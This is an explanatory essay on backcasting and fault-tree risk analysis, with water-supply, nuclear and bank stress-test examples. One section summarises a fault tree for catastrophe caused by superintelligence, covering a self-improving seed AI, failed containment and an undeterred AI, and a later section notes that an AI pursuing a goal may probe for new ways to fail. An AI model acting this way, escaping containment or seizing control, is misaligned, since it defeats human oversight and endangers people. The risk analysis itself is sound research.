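# Backcasting from undesirable outcomes to identify risk scenarios

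## What it means to work backwards from a feared outcome

In backcasting, an analyst describes a future condition, called the end state, and works back to the present, identifying at each stage what would have to be true just before. Energy planners developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s for futures they wanted to bring about, but an analyst can also start from a future people fear, such as the failure of a bank or a permanent dictatorship. The result is a set of pathways, each a sequence of conditions and events that leads from the present to the end state. Backcasting is one way to produce what risk analysts call a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about, whether or not anyone intends it.

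Much recent work of this kind concerns artificial intelligence and often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lock-in. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values prevail, becomes stable for centuries or longer. Reasoning backwards from lock-in appeals to analysts partly because they have few if any clear historical cases from which to estimate how often it happens.

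### Forecasts, forward scenarios and backcasts

*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) follows an older scheme that sorts studies of the future by the question they answer. Forecasting deals with what will happen, and it works as long as the system under study stays roughly as it is. A utility can therefore forecast next winter's demand for electricity fairly well, but demand in fifty years hardly at all. Forward scenario building deals with what can happen, reasoning from present conditions and trends to the outcomes they could produce. Mander et al. (2008), who reviewed energy scenarios for Britain, call such scenarios "prospective" and describe them as extending key drivers into the future. Backcasting deals with how a specific target could be reached.

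An analyst who builds scenarios forwards from the present leaves the end open, and so may never reach the outcome that matters. In backcasting, the analyst starts with that outcome fixed and so always includes it, however improbable it is. This is useful when the outcome is rare and terrible, but it also causes the method's main weakness.

### From soft energy paths to energy backcasting

In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, compared two futures for American energy. Most official projections extended recent growth. In these projections, annual primary energy use would rise from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units to between 130 and 170 quadrillion by 2000, when the country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors.

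Lovins worked backwards from a 2025 in which the United States would meet virtually all its energy needs from sun, wind, plant matter and similar sources. For those sources to suffice, demand had to stay low, so Americans had to get about twice as much use out of each unit of energy by around the turn of the century. Renewable supply would take decades to grow, so Lovins proposed filling the gap with a temporary expansion of coal, burnt in cleaner and mostly smaller plants. Working back to the present, Lovins argued that the choice had to be made now, because committing money and institutions to large power stations would make the renewable path less and less attainable. Lovins thought this path "would be invisible to anyone working forward in time by incremental ad-hocracy".

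Lovins later called the approach "backwards-looking analysis". According to *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014), the Canadian researcher John Robinson turned it into a procedure and named it backcasting in *Energy backcasting* (1982), crediting Lovins. In Robinson's procedure, the analyst determines objectives, specifies goals and constraints, describes the present system, lists the outside variables, then constructs the scenario and studies its impacts. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended the method to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

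The purpose of backcasting was to test feasibility. The Cynefin Co's *Backcasting* (2012) quotes Robinson's definition, in which the analyst works back from a desirable end point to determine its "physical feasibility" and the policies it would require. Damsø and colleagues studied whether the Danish Region of Zealand could run entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. Left unchecked, demand would grow from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187, while the region's renewable resources came to 129. With every available saving, demand would fall to 75. The goal is therefore feasible only with energy savings, so planners know to focus on those savings.

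### What changes when the end state is one to avoid

Robinson remarked in 1990 that backcasting could also help people avoid or anticipate undesirable futures, and Kishita and colleagues allow for an "undesirable future endpoint" when they introduce the method. The field has mostly not developed this idea. Kishita and colleagues hold that a backcasting study always starts from a goal, and the three methodologies they compare all aim at sustainable futures. Feared end states appear in more peripheral work, often in workshops. One exercise, *Future backwards*, has groups trace turning points back from a dystopia as well as from a utopia. The American Alliance of Museums' *It's a poor sort of memory that only works backwards* invites museum staff to pick a frightening element of an imagined future, work out the steps that led there, and decide how to avoid taking the first ones.

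The reasoning is the same whether the outcome is hoped for or feared, but when it is feared, a missing step is good news, and the next question is how to keep it missing. The number of pathways also matters more. Zealand's planners needed only one workable route to their goal, but someone trying to prevent an outcome has to consider every workable route, because closing one leaves the others open. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) notes in its guide *Backcasting* that the method does little for divergent thinking and that people remain prone to optimism even when they work backwards. These limitations are a nuisance when planning towards a goal but serious when looking for dangers, because nobody guards against a pathway they haven't thought of.

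A desired future also has people working towards it, who will try again when a step fails. APA Blog's *Backcasting* (2026) makes the related point that a scenario becomes more likely when enough people work towards it. A feared future may also have such people, such as a plotter or an invading army, and the analyst then has to plan as they would and expect them to adapt. If nobody is working towards it, each step needs its own cause. Publishing a pathway to disaster is meant to make the disaster less likely, but a detailed enough account could also show someone how to cause it.

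Feasibility is also harder to judge. The Cynefin Co observes that backcasters have often worked on problems such as energy, where scientists and engineers can determine objectively whether the necessary steps are feasible, even if political support is in doubt. A feared outcome may depend on something nobody can calculate, such as whether soldiers would obey an unlawful order.

The risk analyst Mark Jablonowski made an early proposal to apply backcasting to catastrophic risk in *Avoiding Risk Dilemmas Using Backcasting* (2007). He was concerned with minimax, a precautionary rule under which a decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The rule is of little help when the worst result of every option is a catastrophe. For example, a valley may depend on an old dam that could collapse and drown thousands, while removing the dam could leave as many to starve in a drought.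 Jablonowski calls such cases "doomed if we do, doomed if we don't" dilemmas. He proposes using backcasting to look for safer alternatives in advance. In the valley, that would mean describing a future with enough water and no such dam, then working back to what somebody must start building now. In *Can We Avoid Risk Dilemmas?* (2007), Jablonowski concedes that zero risk is unattainable and aims instead for something like a natural background level.

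This is backcasting to avoid catastrophe, but it still starts from a goal. An analyst who started from the collapsed dam would learn other things, such as which cracks, rainfall and skipped inspections come before a collapse. Both exercises are worth doing, because it is hard to judge how urgently the valley needs its alternative to the dam without some idea of how the dam might fail.

### The procedure, applied to a town's water

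An imaginary town of 20,000 people can illustrate the steps in order. A river fills the town's only reservoir, a treatment works cleans the water, and pumps lift it into a hilltop tank that holds one day's supply.

The analyst begins by defining the end state precisely, for example as "most households get no drinkable water from their taps for three consecutive days." This definition includes water that flows but is poisonous, and excludes a broken main that a crew repairs by evening. "The town loses its water" is too vague, since it could mean a burst pipe in one street.

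The next step is to ask what must have been true just before the outcome. Either the taps are dry or the water in them is unsafe. If they are dry and the pipes below the tank are sound, the tank is empty and nothing is refilling it. The tank holds a day's supply, so for the taps to stay dry for three days, the works must have been out of action for about four. Working back one step has added this four-day requirement, which was not in the definition and already rules out most ordinary breakdowns.

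The analyst repeats the question until each chain reaches something that is true today or could begin tomorrow. What could stop a treatment works for four days? The reservoir might have fallen below the intake pipe, and behind that lie two dry winters and a council that put off restrictions. The electricity might have failed, which requires a storm that cuts the line and a backup generator that has run out of fuel, and behind that lies a fact anyone can check this afternoon: the generator has fuel for twelve hours. (Engineers draw this kind of branching as a fault tree.)

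Working backwards takes some discipline. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) point out in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that the details of a study determine whether people genuinely work their pathways back from the future or outline them from the present with the end in mind. Someone who starts from the present when considering how a water treatment works might shut down will think of a storm, because there was one last year. If they keep asking what could stop the works for four days, they may also notice that only one firm delivers its chlorine.

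After mapping several pathways to the feared outcome, the analyst looks for steps that many or all of them require. A good way to find these steps is to consider possible interventions and check which pathways each one would leave open.

| Pathway | Why the works supplies no safe water | Does a bigger tank stop it? | Does a pipe from the next town stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | The reservoir is below the intake | No, it only delays it | Yes, if the next town uses a different river |
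| Power failure | The line is down and the generator is out of fuel | Yes, if repairs finish within the extra time | Yes, if the next town still has power |
| Diesel spill | Staff shut the intake, or diesel gets past them | Only if they shut it in time and the river clears quickly | Yes, after crews flush the pipes |
| Chlorine shortage | The works cannot disinfect the water | No, unless deliveries soon resume | Yes, if the next town has another supplier |

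All four pathways depend on the town having no other source of treated water. A bigger tank helps against short interruptions, while the pipe helps, with some conditions, against everything on the list.

Next the analyst chooses indicators and interventions. An indicator is an observable sign that events are following a pathway, such as the reservoir's level for the time of year, the result of the monthly generator test, or the number of days of chlorine in stock. It must appear early enough for someone to act. If the pipe takes two years to build and the reservoir can empty in eight months, a low reservoir can trigger restrictions on use, but it comes too late to trigger construction of the pipe. Wilson and colleagues complain that backcasting studies often have only a weak link to present policy, and calculating lead times helps strengthen that link.

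The last step is a forward check, in which the analyst reruns each pathway from the present to the end state to see whether each step makes the next one likely. Suppose a pathway says that a storm cuts the power line and the works stand idle for four days. Repair crews would set out within hours and somebody would send a fuel lorry, so the pathway needs a further condition, perhaps floods that close the roads. This gap is easy to miss when working backwards, because an empty generator does explain a stopped pump. Working forwards makes it easier to notice how people would react. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project with a check of this kind. The team took several scenarios for 2090, one of them a collapse, and traced their drivers back to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forward from 2035 to 2060 to compare the results for plausibility.

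### Why a common precursor can be a poor warning

Backcasting can show what usually precedes an outcome. It cannot show how often those precursors lead to the outcome, and people confuse the two very easily. Bayes' rule gives the relation between them:

P(outcome given precursor) = P(precursor given outcome) × P(outcome) ÷ P(precursor)

Suppose a town has a 1% chance of losing its water supply in the next ten years, and the council puts off maintenance at the waterworks in 90% of the possible futures where this happens, but in only 40% of all possible futures. If the council does put off maintenance, the chance of losing the water supply rises to 0.90 × 0.01 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25%.

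Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible histories of a town end with dry or poisoned taps, and that 90 of those include postponed maintenance. If 4,000 histories include postponed maintenance altogether, only 2.25% of them end badly. Someone who had just read ten vivid accounts of the town's ruin, nine of them with a negligent council, would probably guess a much higher figure. Good maintenance changes the risk by a larger factor than postponed maintenance does. Postponing it raises the risk from 1% to 2.25%, while keeping it up lowers the risk to about 0.17%, or 10 of the remaining 6,000 histories.

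A precursor is alarming when it seldom occurs without the feared outcome. Had postponed maintenance appeared in only 2% of all histories, the same calculation would give 45%. Until someone builds the pipe, the town's lack of a second source is present in every history, whether or not the water is lost, so observing it leaves the chance of loss at 1%. It is useless as an indicator, but it is the best place on the list to intervene. Analysts therefore have to pick indicators by how rare they are when things go well, and shared steps by how hard it is for the outcome to occur without them.

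The 40% in this example could not have come from a backcast, because a backcaster looks only at histories that end in the feared outcome. It has to come from records of ordinary years or from reasoning forwards. The 90% is also unreliable when the pathways are imagined, since nine out of ten scenarios may share a feature only because the same few people wrote them in one sitting. Water companies keep records that can correct both figures, but for an outcome that has never happened, both are matters of judgement.

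## Fault trees, from engineering accidents to AI catastrophe

Engineers had a formal method for working back from failures more than a decade before Lovins applied the approach to energy. Their tool is the fault tree, which formalizes the branching in the imaginary town's water example. The tree starts with the end state, called the top event, such as "the waterworks has no electricity". Below it are levels of causes, ending in basic events, which are failures simple enough for someone to estimate how often they happen.

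Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur, while the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. The waterworks loses its electricity if the grid supply fails AND the backup generator fails. The grid supply fails if a storm brings down the line OR a fault develops at the substation.

An engineer can use the gates to work out which combinations of basic events would cause the top event. *Fault Tree Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Nottingham, defines a cut set as a list of component failures that causes the system to fail, and a minimal cut set as one in which every item is necessary. The waterworks has two minimal cut sets: storm plus generator, and substation plus generator. A shared step can now be defined exactly as an event that belongs to every minimal cut set, as the generator's failure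 does here. The slides also note that a system has no unique fault tree. Two engineers may draw the waterworks differently, and comparing their minimal cut sets will show whether they disagree about which combinations of events cause the top event.

An event tree works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It starts from one initiating event, such as the storm, and traces the outcomes that could follow. The tree first branches on whether the generator starts and, if it does, branches again on whether a lorry can bring more fuel within twelve hours. Each branch has its own probability, and the outcomes range from a brief flicker of the lights to four idle days. Risk analysts often use the two kinds of tree together. The event tree shows which safety systems would have to fail after the initiating event, and analysts use a fault tree for each system to estimate the probability that it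 fails.

### What a false assumption of independence costs

Suppose that in any one winter a storm brings down the line with probability 0.1 (event A), the substation develops a fault with probability 0.05 (B), and the generator is out of order with probability 0.2 (C). The top event needs C together with A or B. If the three are independent, the calculation is:

P(top event) = P(C) × [1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))] = 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.029

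The waterworks therefore has a 2.9% chance of losing its electricity. The same formula shows what different repairs would buy.

| Change | Chance of losing electricity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Halve the chance of a substation fault (B) | 2.45% |
| Halve the chance that a storm cuts the line (A) | 1.95% |
| Halve the chance that the generator is out of order (C) | 1.45% |
| Bury the line, so that storms never cut it | 1.0% |

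Halving the probability of C halves the whole risk because C is in both cut sets, whereas halving that of A leaves the substation pathway unchanged. Burying the line reduces the risk even more, but presumably costs much more than servicing a generator.

Now suppose that any storm bad enough to bring down the line also floods the generator, so that A never occurs without C. The three individual probabilities are unchanged and would still match maintenance records, but a storm is now enough by itself to cut off electricity. The chance of losing electricity is 0.1 from storms, plus 0.05 × 0.1 from substation faults in winters when the generator is out of order for some other reason. The total is 10.5%, more than three and a half times the first answer. Dependence can also lower the risk. If staff service the generator so carefully before each storm that A and C never coincide, the risk falls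 to 1%.

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, because the builders had not kept the control cables apart (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). If each system had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all five would be one in ten billion. Engineers call failures that share a single cause common-cause or common-mode failures. A backcaster can look for them by going through each minimal cut set and asking what single event could produce everything in it.

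The arithmetic can go wrong even with the right inputs. Software usually works from the minimal cut sets, and a common shortcut is to add up their probabilities. For the waterworks this gives 3%, which is close enough to 2.9%. Such approximations may cause more serious errors on large trees. *Can We Trust PSA?* (PSA stands for "probabilistic safety assessment") reports that the minimal cut set technique gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

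### From Minuteman to the Reactor Safety Study

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson of Bell Labs developed the fault tree with A. Mearns in about 1961 for the US Air Force, which wanted to evaluate the launch control system of its new nuclear missile, Minuteman. Dave Haasl of Boeing saw the method's wider value in 1963, and Boeing then applied it to the entire missile system and later to commercial aircraft. The method suits a missile launch system well because the designers know every component, and accidental launches are too dangerous to estimate their frequency by waiting for them to happen.

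Nuclear power had a similar shortage of accidents. According to the historian Tom Wellock in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped to persuade people that accidents at reactors would hardly ever happen, but for most of the 1960s they lacked both the data and an accepted method to prove it. In 1972 the commission began a large study under Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine, a member of its own staff. The NRC, the commission's successor, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The team used event trees to trace accident sequences and fault trees to estimate how likely the safety systems were to fail. According to the press release, the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant was one in five billion per year.

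Critics attacked these numbers, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended wider use of it. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too small. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

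Some of the errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team could not quantify how well operators would improvise during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry, so it gave them no credit for improvising. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis report with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, and concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

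In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commission also said in a policy statement that it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It still allowed its staff to use the method to compare accident sequences or designs.

About two months later, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had named as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The fault tree had identified the right kind of accident, even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk. This is encouraging for someone backcasting from an event that has never happened, because the list of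 pathways may be useful long before the probabilities are.

### The branches nobody drew

Lewis and colleagues thought that list could never be complete in a mathematical sense, so they asked whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the overall risk. They could not agree on an answer. Nobody had found such a sequence since the study was published, but some members had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. Several hundred reactor-years of operation limited how far the study could have underestimated the risk, because a much larger risk would probably have become apparent. But that upper limit was still up to a hundred times the study's figure, and one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could justify confidence in any figure far below the limit.

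An experiment published by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in 1978 suggests that people seldom feel this uncertainty strongly enough. As Slovic and colleagues describe it, they showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each. Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The experimenters later repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average.

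| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other problems" if nothing were lost | Their actual estimate | Share of the removed probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

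The third column comes from 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. Most of the missing probability went to the branches that remained. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing probability and students with the same tree moved 16%. With so few mechanics, some of the difference may be chance. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what the experimenters had removed.

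In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An analyst who forgets a pathway may therefore set the wrong priorities and, worse, believe the system is safer than it is.

The best remedy depends on why this happens. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. If the missing causes don't come to mind, prompts and fresh participants should help. If the labels are ambiguous, so that an ignition fault can pass for a battery fault, clearer definitions should help. Credibility is harder to deal with. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the important causes, so an official-looking tree could discourage the search for causes that it is meant to prompt.

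Omissions from a fault tree can make a risk estimate too low or too high. The estimate is too low if the tree leaves out a branch under an OR gate, because a pathway is missing, and too high if it leaves out a condition under an AND gate, because a pathway then looks easier than it is. The reactor study made the second kind of omission when it left out operators' ability to improvise, since a melt required both that the equipment fail and that the operators not find a way round the failure. A forward check is good at finding missing AND conditions, but missing OR branches are harder to find because rerunning the known pathways doesn't reveal an unknown one.

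Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts tend to leave out. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage rose. In both cases the engineers knew the components well but missed an interaction, either between the components or between the structure and the people living near it.

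### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies the fault tree to an event with no operating record. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In the scenario, a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software goes through successive improvements, called a takeoff, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate the world. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all under AND gates.

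| Condition | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through a takeoff is possible | Perhaps nature: some researchers doubt that humans could build such an AI |
| People create a seed AI | Review boards that stop risky projects or redirect their funds |
| Containment fails | Built-in restrictions on the AI, other AIs that police it, or enhanced humans who keep up with it |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | More research into safe goals |
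| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Perhaps intelligence itself, if very intelligent minds become cooperative, which other researchers dispute |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Perhaps the threat of retaliation, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI with such an advantage would be undeterrable |

The catastrophe in this scenario requires all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents it. People can act on only about half of them. They have no control over whether superintelligence is possible, and they cannot count on the AI to improve its own goals. The model's interventions therefore concern creating the seed AI, containing it, and giving it safe goals.

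The tree branches further below these conditions. A seed AI might be a wholly new design, borrow partly from the brain, or emulate a whole brain. For each line of work on safe goals, the model lists five ways to fail: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

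Barrett and Baum also say they don't know which type some of the gates should be. One part of the tree lists four kinds of safety measure that designers might build into the seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same during self-improvement, openness to correction, and a catch-all for other measures. If any one of these would keep the AI safe, this part of the defence fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If safety needs all four, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. They use the label "AND/OR?" for this gate.

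Suppose each of four measures independently has a 20% chance of failing. The defence then fails 0.16% of the time with an AND gate and 59% of the time with an OR gate. Knowing which gate is right matters more than any plausible refinement of the 20% estimate. The two are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but their next sentence describes a case that requires both. By their own definition of containment, both must fail, since an AI that never takes off does not need to be contained.

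Anyone estimating probabilities for the six conditions would also have to account for the dependence between them. In a fast takeoff, people have no time to intervene, so attempts to contain the AI while it improves itself would probably fail, as would attempts to train its goals during the takeoff. A single cause would defeat both defences, much as the storm in the town takes out both the power line and the generator. Barrett and Baum describe these connections in their text, but multiplying six separate probabilities would ignore them and could make catastrophe look much less likely than it is.

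The tree also covers only AI catastrophes that involve recursive self-improvement. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control of the future to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe. A reader who thinks it is would need a shorter tree, without the three conditions about unsafe goals and actions. Barrett and Baum guard against omissions within that scope by including catch-all boxes such as "other seed AI" and "other failure", but the car experiment suggests that estimators would assign far too little probability to them.

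### Working from both ends

Barrett and Baum argue that analysing this kind of catastrophe is not fundamentally different from analysing other technological catastrophes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. In probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in the 1975 reactor study, analysts trace the routes to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. For a power grid, an analyst can list the generators, lines and transformers, and combine their failure rates. A modern AI system has no comparable parts list, its workings are opaque, and developers keep changing it. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its risks to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running.

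Their most serious objection is that an AI system may find new ways to fail. Unlike a faulty pump, an AI system pursuing a goal might try one branch under an OR gate after another until something worked. Failure rates measured in ordinary use would then be a poor guide to the risk. This seriously undermines any attempt to assign failure rates to the lower branches, as engineers do for valves, but matters less for a tree of broad conditions like Barrett and Baum's, which still shows what has to go wrong.

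Wisakanto and colleagues respond by working in both directions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the procedure. Assessors start from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace their effects forwards into society. They also start from the kinds of harm they want to avoid and trace backwards to the features that would make them possible. Working forwards can reveal harms that nobody had anticipated, while working backwards can reveal dangerous capabilities that nobody had thought to test. Where a chain from one end fails to meet a chain from the other, assessors know to investigate further.

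To limit omissions, the assessors go through a fixed list of system features instead of relying on the dangers people already discuss. They then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, perhaps a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions. Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like one in five billion, but assessors can still choose the wrong band if they treat dependent failures as independent. In the waterworks example, wrongly assuming independence would have put the risk between 1% and 10%, when it was above 10%.

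A Bayesian network can represent dependence properly. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event can vary with the events that influence it. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage for modelling a cyberattack, where each stage depends on the success of the one before. But modelling dependence can require many more probabilities. Six independent yes-or-no conditions need six, but if any of them may depend on any others, a full description needs 63. Experts have trouble giving well-calibrated estimates of even a few such probabilities, and for unprecedented events there is little data to correct them.

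Jackson and colleagues conclude that classical risk assessment fits AI poorly without significant adaptation, because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance how a system might fail. They call the adapted version "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of the paper's authors, so this judgment is not independent. The case for the adapted version would be stronger if separate teams assessed the same AI system and put its risks in the same bands.

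## The European Central Bank's 2026 reverse stress test

Backcasting is unusually exact for a bank because it can express the outcome it fears as a single number, usually its core capital ratio. Core capital (formally Common Equity Tier 1, or CET1) is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors calculate the ratio by dividing core capital by the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. A bank with €15 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 15%.

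In an ordinary stress test, supervisors write a scenario, such as a recession with falling house prices, and each bank works out what would happen to its capital ratio. Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), concluded in *Stress tests in uncertain times* (2025) that the euro area's banks would remain resilient in that year's adverse scenario. Such a result is little evidence of how banks would fare in other scenarios. In 2026 the ECB therefore reversed the test. It specified a fall in the capital ratio of at least 300 basis points (three percentage points) and told 110 banks to find geopolitical events that would cause it.

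The example bank's core capital ratio would fall from 15% to 12%, a loss of about €3 billion if its risk-weighted assets stayed the same. This would not necessarily put the bank in breach of its capital requirements. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in November 2025 that the ECB's overall core capital requirements and guidance for 2026 came to 11.2%. The ECB's end state is thus a heavy loss, whereas British regulators, who had made reverse stress tests compulsory fifteen years earlier, chose failure.

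### Testing a business plan to failure

Stress tests served banks badly before the 2008 financial crisis. *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency* (McNeil, 2012) lists some of the reasons. Most banks had never tested the whole firm at once, and tests often shocked only one risk factor at a time, such as share prices or interest rates. Historical scenarios were too mild and missed the risks in new products. Invented scenarios were guesswork, and it was hard to persuade senior managers to take the extreme ones seriously.

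Bank managers can dismiss a scenario as far-fetched when a stress test starts from it. A reverse stress test makes this harder because it starts from the bank's failure, and managers must identify the least far-fetched route to it.

In 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, proposed that firms consider the scenarios "most likely to cause their current business model to become unviable". The requirement took effect for banks in December 2010. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later took over bank supervision from the FSA. Its later version of the rule, *Reverse Stress Testing*, requires a firm to "test its business plan to failure". The firm must identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is greater than the firm is willing to bear, it must act to prevent or reduce it.

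The FSA's *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), a set of answers to firms' questions, defines the failure of a business plan as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm, so that others will no longer deal with it or give it capital. This can happen long before the firm runs out of money. The discovery of a large internal fraud, for example, could cause it within days. The FSA also accepted scenarios in which a firm takes too little risk and loses its business to competitors that take more.

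A firm could begin its backcast at any of several points, such as market participants noticing that the firm had lent too much to a risky sector, other banks refusing to trade with it, or its revenue disappearing. In a real failure, these would happen in that order. The scenario had to end in failure even after managers had used every remedy they already had, so the rule included a kind of forward check. A scenario that managers could stop did not count, although the FSA was interested in any weaknesses it uncovered.

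Firms then narrowed a wide set of scenarios down to the most plausible. The FSA let them rank the scenarios and did not ask for probabilities. This avoids much spurious precision, but a ranking only shows which route to failure is most likely, and failure itself may still be very unlikely.

The FSA also said it would not use the results directly to demand more capital. A firm that expected every weakness it found to raise its capital requirement would have a good reason not to search thoroughly.

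### The most plausible way to lose a given amount

Mathematicians can replace the firm's ranking with a calculation. They describe a scenario as a list of numbers, one for each risk factor, and write the bank's loss as a function of those numbers. According to McNeil, a forward test finds the scenario with the worst loss in a plausible set, while a reverse test finds the most plausible of all the scenarios that would ruin the bank.

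This requires a measure of plausibility. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, describe as roughly the number of standard deviations between a scenario and what people expect:

D(s) = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)]

Here s is the scenario, μ is the list of expected values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each factor varies and how the factors move together. The larger the distance, the less plausible the scenario. A reverse stress test then becomes:

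minimise D(s), subject to loss(s) ≥ threshold

Suppose a bank faces only two risk factors, geopolitical tension (x) and the depth of a recession (y). Each is measured in standard deviations from its expected value, and for now the two are independent. The distance is then √(x² + y²), the ordinary distance from the origin on a graph. Let the bank's loss be 3x + 4y and the threshold be 10.

Every point on the line 3x + 4y = 10 costs the bank exactly 10. The most plausible scenario is the point nearest the origin. The shortest path from the origin to the line is perpendicular to it, so it moves 3 units in x for every 4 in y. Substituting x = 3t and y = 4t into the equation gives 25t = 10, so t = 0.4 and the scenario is (1.2, 1.6). Its distance from the origin is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2.

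| Tension (x) | Recession (y) | Loss | Distance | Likelihood relative to (1.2, 1.6), if the factors follow a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 10 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.32 |
| 3.33 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 0.03 |

A bank that shocked one factor at a time, as many did before 2008, would find only the last two rows. It would conclude that a loss of 10 required either a recession 2.5 standard deviations deep or an extraordinary political crisis, and it would miss the more likely case of two fairly ordinary shocks happening together.

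Dependence between risks makes the bad outcome more likely, as it did when one storm could disable both the town's power line and its generator. If tension and recession have a correlation of 0.5, the most plausible scenario moves to about (1.35, 1.49) and its distance falls from 2 to 1.64. The chance of losing 10 or more rises from 2.3% to 5%. A bank that got the correlation wrong would still find a sensible-looking scenario, but it would badly misjudge how likely such a loss is.

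For this bank, the forward test gives the same scenario. The worst loss within two standard deviations is 10, which again occurs at (1.2, 1.6). A reverse test requires someone to decide beforehand how bad an outcome to consider, while a forward test requires them to decide how unlikely a scenario to consider. For geopolitics, the first decision is much easier.

### Many scenarios for one loss

Setting the loss to 10 gives one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many scenarios satisfy it. A real bank has hundreds of risk factors and far more ways to reach the same loss. Picking the nearest scenario gives a definite answer, but a board that prepares only for (1.2, 1.6) may overlook (2, 1), which is about 60% as likely and requires different preparations.

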